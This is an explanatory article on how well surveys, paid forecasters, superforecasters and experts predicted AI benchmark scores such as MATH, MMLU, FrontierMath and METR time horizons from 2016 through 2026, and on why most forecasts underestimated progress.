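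The form of the question also changes the answer. In 2016, people asked when AI would have a 50% chance of composing a top-40 song gave a median of ten years, but others asked for the chance within ten years gave 27.5%, not the 50% that would have been consistent. The effect is larger for remote events. In 2023, researchers were asked about machines outperforming people at every task. Those who gave a number of years put a 50% chance of this 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues regard such gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts and don't know which form of question is better.

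Many respondents probably answered on the spot, since only 7.6% of those surveyed in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about when machines would reach human level. The surveys also covered machine learning as a whole, so someone who worked on robot arms or image recognition might have been forecasting progress in translation.

Bias in who replied is a smaller worry, but not negligible. The invitations were vague about the survey's contents, which made it harder for people with strong opinions to select themselves, and in 2023 the organisers paid respondents $50. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common in a sample of respondents as in a sample of people who had not replied. Companies were building the largest language models, so their staff may have known of results that others had yet to see. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to take part.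 Most personal characteristics had no clear relation to forecasts of human-level AI, but Grace and colleagues did not report the same check for individual language milestones.

These weaknesses make a miss of one or two years on a single milestone nearly meaningless. But they don't easily explain why the 2016 answers erred mostly in one direction on language and code, and mostly in the opposite direction on games and robots.

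Researchers' later statements agree with the surveys. Planned Obsolescence quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by systems like ChatGPT. Douglas Hofstadter, who had doubted that the Winograd challenge would lead anywhere, recalled expecting "hundreds of years" to pass before anything remotely like a human mind appeared. Such statements are weak evidence, because a journalist has more reason to quote a researcher who was astonished than one who was not.

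### Forecasts of benchmark scores before mid-2021

None of the three surveys included a question about scores on GLUE, SuperGLUE or the Winograd schemas. The first took place two years before GLUE existed, and the last took place after models had outscored people on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. The 2019 survey came between GLUE's release and those results, but its published summary concerns near-term milestones and human-level AI. The surveys therefore can't show whether researchers foresaw how quickly models would reach human level on these benchmarks.

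A popular question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when a single AI system will be able to interpret ambiguous sentences, pass the SAT (an American college admissions test), play video games and convince judges that it is human. Winograd schemas test the first of these skills. But the system must do all four, so a late forecast may reflect doubts about the games or the judges, and we can't tell from it when forecasters expected machines to interpret the sentences.

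The forecaster Vasco Grilo, whose figures Alexander reports, compared Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple rule based only on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI, about 70% as much. Forecasters thus had some skill on AI, but less than on other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder. This is mostly indirect evidence about benchmark forecasts, since a typical question was whether a company would release a product by a certain month.

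In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised a contest that produced the earliest forecasts of benchmark scores cited by the blog Planned Obsolescence. The blog found no similar predictions about MATH or MMLU from other machine-learning researchers. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower than that of the contest's paid forecasters, but he had the impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues.

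## How well did paid forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU?

In 2021, forecasters competing for cash prizes expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH's competition problems by June 2022, but Google's Minerva solved 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated the top score on MMLU, a test of specialist knowledge, by ten points. In mid-2022, after seeing those results, Steinhardt and Metaculus users predicted the next year's scores to within about five points, but the prize contestants were far off on MMLU again.

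### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's group at Berkeley had helped to create MATH and MMLU. In August 2021 it opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Before the contest closed at the end of September, 60 to 70 people predicted the best published score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four dates.

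Two of the benchmarks tested computer vision instead of language. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises actions in short videos. The other measures how often a system correctly labels small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection after an adversary has altered them slightly to mislead it. The table gives the contestants' combined forecasts for the first date.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
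|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Altered pictures | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The contestants gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could also check how unlikely they had considered the actual results. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges they had given a 90% chance. According to Planned Obsolescence, they had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The two vision results were towards the edges of the forecasts but not implausible. If the four questions were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more 90% ranges only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU scores both depend on progress in language models, so the same mistake may partly explain both misses.

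Progress on altered pictures was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that models' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability.

Models passed the MMLU forecast early. The best score was about 49% when the contest opened, so the forecast implied a gain of roughly eight points in ten months. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed, and Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022, according to a list in Steinhardt (2022), *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

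On MATH, the contestants expected scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that these forecasts were so high. He wrote that he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, and that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, also thought the others expected too much progress on MATH by 2025. In 2022, Minerva scored within two points of the forecast for 2025.

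The contestants were not a panel from Good Judgment, the company that awards the title "superforecaster", though Planned Obsolescence and Steinhardt have both called them superforecasters. Steinhardt later said they had not seemed especially good at questions about AI. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how Good Judgment's own forecasters would have done in 2021.

### How Minerva gained 43 points

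The highest published score on MATH before Minerva was GPT-2's 6.9%. Lewkowycz and colleagues built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model that Google had trained in three sizes. The table shows how much each step added to the score.

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Minerva, one attempt | 14.1 | 27.6 | 33.6 |
| Minerva, most common answer | 25.4 | 43.4 | 50.3 |

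The largest gain came from extra training on mathematics. The researchers collected 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and from web pages containing formulas. Programs that gather web text for language models had often discarded formulas, so the researchers wrote theirs to keep them. The largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new mixture, yet its score rose by 24.8 points. Like PaLM, it was not trained on MATH problems, except for any that the web pages contained. Its prompt included four worked examples, which led it to write out a solution before answering.

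Voting added another 16.7 points. The model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers took the final answer that came up most often.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. A single attempt will usually be wrong, but over 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 19 times and each wrong one four or five times, so the vote will nearly always pick the right one. Voting works because a problem usually has only one right answer and many possible wrong ones, but it fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

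The remaining 1.9 points are PaLM's gain over the old GPT-2 record. PaLM had several hundred times as many parameters, so size by itself did little. The smallest Minerva beat the contestants' forecast with a single attempt per problem, and with voting it passed 20%, which they had thought extremely unlikely. To predict this, they would have had to allow for better data and for a voting method first described in 2022. The evidence they had in 2021 suggested otherwise, because larger models had barely improved on MATH and writing out the working had lowered scores.

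Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had memorised MATH. They took the 100 problems that the middle-sized model had solved most consistently across attempts, and found none of them in the mathematical web pages it had trained on. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 solved problems, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. The improvement extended beyond MATH, as Minerva's largest version scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, where the national average was 57% in 2021.

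Some of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, which MATH's scoring ignores. The researchers read the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers relied on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. If the 8% rate also applied to the best score, counting only sound solutions would lower that score to about 46%, still far above the forecast.

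### The answer a day earlier

Google released Minerva's results on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, which Steinhardt heard was a coincidence. Until then, the best published score was 6.9%, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues. *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the previous record at 8.8%, the same as PaLM's score. By either figure, if the forecasts had come due a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of 38 points too low.

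Neither record reflected what existing models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's newest publicly available language model at the time, and it scored 19.1%. Anyone with access could have run the same test and published the result before the deadline. The old record had lasted partly because hardly anyone had reported a newer model's score on the full test.

Drori and colleagues had already reported a much higher score on MATH, 81.1%, in a version of their paper dated 1 June 2022. Their system used OpenAI's Codex to turn each problem into a short computer program, then ran the program to get the answer. If Steinhardt had accepted that score, the forecast would have been off by 68 points on both 29 and 30 June.

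There were good reasons not to accept it:

- The researchers used 90 problems, 15 from each of six topics, whereas the full test has 5,000. They left out problems that required an image or a proof.
- When a program gave a wrong answer, the system tried again with up to five solved examples. It needed the answer key to know when to stop. Before these retries, the score was 72.2%.
- The mathematical work was often done by existing software. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) points out that the neural network mainly translated each problem into instructions for SymPy, an algebra package.

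The last point depends on what MATH is supposed to measure. The students whose results gave the human scores did their calculations by hand, and many competition problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possibilities. In a comment on Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, someone who had helped collect the human scores said that the ban on calculators dated from early 2022. But the rules Steinhardt printed in July 2022 do not mention a ban, and he listed calculators among the ways scores might improve over the next year.

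Minerva's release date explains only the error in the first MATH forecast. If Google had released the model a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked accurate, but the forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low. A similar delay would not have made the MMLU forecast look accurate, because Chinchilla's result came out three months before the deadline.

### Did the contest bring out people's real expectations?

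Hypermind's website limited how widely contestants could spread their probabilities. Lifland complained about this before the results were known, writing that all his forecasts would have had much longer tails if the site had allowed it. The limit explains his miss on MMLU better than his miss on MATH. After the results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU score inside his 90% range. On MATH he had not used the full spread available, and he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

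The prizes were also small. Steinhardt calculated that $5,000 per benchmark, shared among 60 to 70 people, came to about $80 each, or $20 for each of the four dates. But the organisers reserved more of the money for the later dates, and only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022. If the organisers divided that $3,000 evenly among the contest's six topics, the MATH forecast for 2022 was worth about $8 to the average contestant.

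Steinhardt also commissioned a separate forecast that avoided both problems. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They used a tool that let them draw a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

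The score of 50.3% was at the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, but it arrived about four years early. Steinhardt inferred that the score would have been much further out in the tail if he had asked the group about 2022. The 2026 forecast was also far too low. Its median must have been below 50.3%, while OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in September 2024.

Low pay and a poor interface probably made the Hypermind forecasts worse, but the well-paid specialists at Samotsvety made a similar mistake with a flexible tool. They answered a different question from the Hypermind contestants, so the comparison cannot show how much of the error better conditions would have removed.

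### The forecasts for June 2023

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt decided to publish forecasts of his own. He spent an hour with his research group on the scores for June 2023 and posted his reasoning in July 2022. For MATH, he combined several estimates:

1. Scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the test's release. At that rate they would reach 85.1% by June 2023.
2. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump. If it continued at 60% of the earlier rate, the score would be about 71%.
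3. Adding up likely improvements to Minerva gave a typical gain of 21 points, which also led to 71%, provided that a large laboratory tried.
4. There was a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress.

He settled on 71%, then raised it to 73% because the median on Metaculus was 74%. That adjustment made his forecast slightly worse.

For MMLU he began with a calculation that needed no new ideas. Minerva scored 75.0% on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, and Chinchilla scored 54.9% on them. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a single model with the strengths of both would improve on Chinchilla's overall score by

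(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points

and reach 74.2%. He expected further gains from larger models and better training, and chose a median of 82%. Hypermind's median at the time was 72.5%, lower than the score that two existing models could already have produced between them.

The next table compares the forecasts with the results. Its first row is a baseline that assumes scores would not change.

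| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change since June 2022 | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73 | 82 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74 | About 82 |
| Result | 69.6 | 86.4 |

Both results were well within the range Steinhardt expected. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Steinhardt thought Metaculus users had done slightly better because they expected a little more progress on both tests and his larger error was underestimating MMLU.

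Hypermind's MATH forecast was reasonable, and the result fell within its fairly narrow range. Its MMLU median was 13.9 points too low, a bigger error than the previous year's 10.4 points, and the true score was far outside its forecast distribution. Steinhardt compared the results with Hypermind's forecasts from mid-August, a month after he had publicly called its MMLU median too low. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had already scored 75.2% on MMLU.

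It isn't clear why the contestants did so badly on MMLU. One of them suggested that the contestants knew less about AI than Metaculus users did, and that uninformed forecasts were drawn down towards the current score because Hypermind displayed it. Someone else wondered whether some forecasts were left over from 2021. The contestants did raise their MATH forecast for 2023 from 21% to 64.1%, but some of them may not have updated their MMLU forecasts.

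On the MMLU question, outsiders were also forecasting a result that some people already knew. The same contestant had stayed out of that question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it.

The July 2022 Metaculus figures are the best ones to compare with Hypermind's, because Metaculus users could keep updating their forecasts as news arrived. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copied Hypermind's rules. The last median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, only 0.2 points from the result, but this isn't evidence of foresight if the forecast was made after OpenAI published the 86.4% in March 2023. Later updating did not help on MATH, where the last median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, further from the result than the 74% of July 2022.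 The result fell just below the middle half of the forecasts.

As Steinhardt acknowledged, two good forecasts are too few to show that anyone is well calibrated. Forecasting MATH scores had also become easier in one respect. In 2021, scores had 93 points left to rise, and nobody had shown that a language model could make rapid progress on the test. Minerva had done so by July 2022, leaving fewer than 50 points to gain.

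### Where the next gain on MATH came from

The score of 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to solve mathematical problems. Steinhardt had published his reasoning in advance, so he could check whether he had been right for the reasons he gave. The table compares, in percentage points, the gain he had thought possible from each change with his later estimate of what it contributed.

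| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 |
| Better step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Mathematical training data | About 5 | −1 |
| Choosing among answers better than by voting | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
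| Total | 14 "easy to imagine" | 18 |

The largest item, step-by-step solutions, came from training that was meant only to change the format of the model's answers. OpenAI's researchers had the model write solutions to practice problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them once. This was to make it put each step on a new line, so that a program could separate the steps. Steinhardt thought this training had also made the model more accurate, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on simpler word problems from 74% to 82%.

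Most of these numbers are informed guesses. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, and nobody had tested the changes one at a time. The figure of 8 equals the gain on the simpler problems, and that gain may not carry over to MATH. The total is also slightly too low, since the score rose 19.3 points, from 50.3% to 69.6%.

The negative entry reflects Steinhardt's mistaken assumption that the next model would have at least as much mathematical training as Minerva. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva, though GPT-4's earlier training may also have included plenty of mathematics. Steinhardt concluded that forecasters should allow for new models being worse than their predecessors in some respects.

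Better methods of choosing answers are credited with zero because of a ruling on eligibility. The same OpenAI paper described a system that judged the steps of each solution and beat voting by about ten points, but its training data broke the contest's rules. Steinhardt both made a forecast and decided which results counted, an arrangement he had admitted beforehand was "perhaps a bit sketchy". Counting the system would not have changed the verdict on his forecast, because a score of about 80% would have fallen near his 70th percentile, about as far above his median as the MMLU result.

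His reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. He had expected most of the improvement to come from larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record with five examples in its prompt and no special training for the test. He had also expected better step-by-step prompting to help. Researchers had such methods by then, but nobody had formally reported a higher MMLU score with them.

### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

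Hypermind contestants predicted in 2021 that the highest MATH score reached would be 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. Metaculus lists no result for either date on its MATH question, but GPT-4 had passed both figures by June 2023, so the contestants' MATH forecasts were too low for all four dates.

In July 2022, Metaculus users expected scores on MATH of 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025. The true figure for 2024 is uncertain. The figure for 2025 was at least 94.8%, the score Metaculus used to settle a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which covered results up to 1 January 2025. The forecast made three years ahead was therefore at least 6.8 points too low, compared with more than 42 points for the 2021 contestants, who were forecasting nearly four years ahead. The final median on the separate question was 95%, but this is not evidence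 of foresight, because the question stayed open for more than three months after OpenAI announced o1's score.

The median forecasts made in July 2022 for MMLU were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. Google's Gemini Ultra had reached 90.0% by December 2023, so the 2024 forecast was also too low, though by less than the MATH forecast for 2025.

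## Have later forecasts been more accurate?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have become more accurate since 2021, especially those made about a year ahead by people who follow AI closely. Most of the large errors were still underestimates. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance to the scores that models later reached on MATH and MMLU. The median answers to a survey about 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and 20 points too low on a third. In 2026, several forecasts about programming and mathematics looked too low within months.

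### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for this tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants gave initial forecasts around July, tried to persuade those who disagreed, and gave final forecasts around October.

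Three of the AI questions asked for the best score on a benchmark: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. A fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, that the two groups gave to what actually happened, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

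| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The benchmark figures must cover a range of scores, because the chance of any exact score is close to zero. They probably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one that models reached.

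These probabilities don't seem to come straight from each group's median forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* gives the experts' median for MATH in 2024 as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%. That forecast implies about a 5% chance, not 21.4%, of a score as high as the 94.8% o1 got on a sample of MATH problems. The institute may have averaged individual probabilities, which could let a few high forecasts raise the figure, or it may have used a lower score than 94.8%. The gap between the two groups is therefore more reliable than either group's exact probability.

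The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which fits Steinhardt's provisional 2023 ranking of the two groups. But even the experts thought three of the four outcomes unlikely. The four failures were related, because all four outcomes depended on progress in language models, and three also depended on mathematics or specialist knowledge.

By one standard, both groups did better than the 2021 contestants, whose 90% ranges missed the results on both MATH and MMLU. A 90% range usually leaves a 5% chance of a higher result, so a result given a 7% or 9% chance of being reached or exceeded would fall just inside it. The tournament's participants were also forecasting about two years ahead, compared with nine months for the contestants' first forecasts.

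They had an advantage on MATH, however, because Minerva's score of 50.3% came out while they were working. This made a large difference. In the superforecasters' first answers, the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, less than five points above Minerva's score. Experts' first answers were much higher, perhaps only because more of them had heard of Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round. One participant cited the results of the 2021 contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

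The superforecasters' worst forecast of the four was for the Olympiad, where nobody had yet reported a result that would have shown them how far off they were.

### Did the experts forecast better in general?

The experts' advantage disappears when the AI questions are combined with the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

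Climate technology explains part of this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI results alone can't show whether the experts understood AI better or tended to expect more from technology in their own field. The experts were also an unusual group. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* notes that 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about advanced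 AI.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the recent trend. Both rules suited the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done worse on AI. After Minerva, it would have predicted a MATH score of 50.3% for 2024, well below even the superforecasters' final forecasts.

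Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median was more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Forecasts about AI have not always been too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy tested forecasts from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress for bias in either direction. If forecasts are unbiased and give the right amount of uncertainty, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast percentiles, a tenth in the next, and so on. Across all the questions, the analysis found no reliable departure from that pattern. But it used the forecasts that stood when each question closed, and forecasters could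 update them until then, so the finding is only weak evidence about the accuracy of predictions made two years ahead.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark. Two of these were FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and the other three were:

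- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches a strong human solution.
- Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

The figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The first column includes the scores OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open.

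| Benchmark | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |

On the four tests scored in per cent, the respondents' median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The median forecasts predicted a total gain of 95 points across the four tests, almost four fifths of the actual 121. The 2021 contestants had predicted less than a quarter of the gain on MATH and MMLU by June 2022, 14 points out of 62.

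The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Before the o3 announcement, the best score was 2%, and the median forecast was about 30% too low. After the announcement, the median was about 10% too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people answered before the announcement and 275 after it, and the two groups' errors partly cancelled out. The starting score and the final score also weren't directly comparable. OpenAI measured the starting score of 24% itself, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI's tests, which never gave o3 more than 18.7%.

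Two other results are uncertain for similar reasons. The RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result don't come from quite the same test.

The Cybench error is too large for such explanations to account for. Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes from the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave. Some described the tasks as hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these might attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried.

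SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the respondents overestimated scores. They argued that companies were competing hard on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly to the limit once they start to climb. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and was puzzled that the score stopped near 80%. It estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI later found faulty checks in the benchmark. If these held scores down, the respondents misjudged the benchmark more than the models' abilities.

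Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, roughly 80% of these ranges should have contained the result.

| Question | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 57.7% |

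The five benchmarks average 81%, which is very good. But every forecaster was predicting the same five numbers, so the 130 or so ranges per question are not independent tests of judgement. A single surprise in late 2025 could have made most of the ranges for one benchmark miss the result. The OSWorld figure may also be slightly out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

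The survey's least accurate forecast was for revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, the growth they expected would have produced only about $22 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

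### Who answered the survey

The respondents were very different from the contestants of 2021. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 had put the date at 2047 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

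A group that expects rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress, whether or not its members have any skill. Epoch AI tested this by comparing respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. Those who expected them later scored slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Short timelines by themselves therefore don't explain the good results. However, 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey had too few sceptics to show how well sceptics would have done.

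Some of the people best known for expecting fast progress expected too much of it in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, both overestimated the RE-Bench score. Their colleague Jonas Vollmer overestimated SWE-bench Verified but came 10th out of 413. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 appeared a week after she answered.

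The task had also become easier since 2021, when forecasters had to guess whether a new method would arrive. After o1 and o3, respondents mainly had to judge how much progress a known method would bring in a year. The survey can't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of better forecasters, because nobody asked the 2021 contestants the same questions.

Five benchmarks in one year are a small sample. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

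### Programming forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and closed it on 25 January. Most of the forecasts can't be scored yet because they are for the end of the year. One question is how many months the "time horizon" of AI models takes to double. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates this measure by timing human experts on a set of software tasks, then estimating the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

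Cotra forecast the same measure on 14 January, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She chose a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the trend, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too low. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, far above her original 80th percentile.

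The estimate that changed Cotra's mind was very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would mean hardly any progress since Opus 4.5. METR's task set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. Cotra relied partly on other evidence. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had written programs, such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

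A larger group made a similar forecast in the spring. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, roughly once a month over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round from 20 April to 11 May. Participants forecast a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires success on 80% of attempts instead of half. The longest such horizon when the round opened was 1.5 hours.

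| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days the record had risen by 1.6 hours, when the median expert expected it to rise by 1.9 hours in more than eight months. It had also passed the public's forecast for the whole year. Part of the jump reflects when METR published its result, not when the model acquired the ability. But the forecasts were also about published results, and they allowed for very little further gain that year.

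The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on both questions, the reverse of 2022. They also raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 more than the experts did. The panel used a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. Different people took part in the tournament and the panel, so this doesn't prove that the superforecasters of 2022 have changed their minds.

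People with much shorter timelines were also surprised. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Some of its staff had overestimated progress in 2025.

### Cotra's mathematics and task forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra also forecast a score of about 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by the end of 2026. She gave no separate number for Tier 4, but expected whatever score her forecast of models' general ability implied. Tier 4 is harder, so that score should have been below 80%. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the revised version suggests her forecast was much too low.

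Her other predictions were about tasks, not benchmarks. She chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She judged them on 13 August, with help from two AI models, and published the results in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% chance | Done by August? | 20% chance | Done by August? |
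|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | No |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | No |
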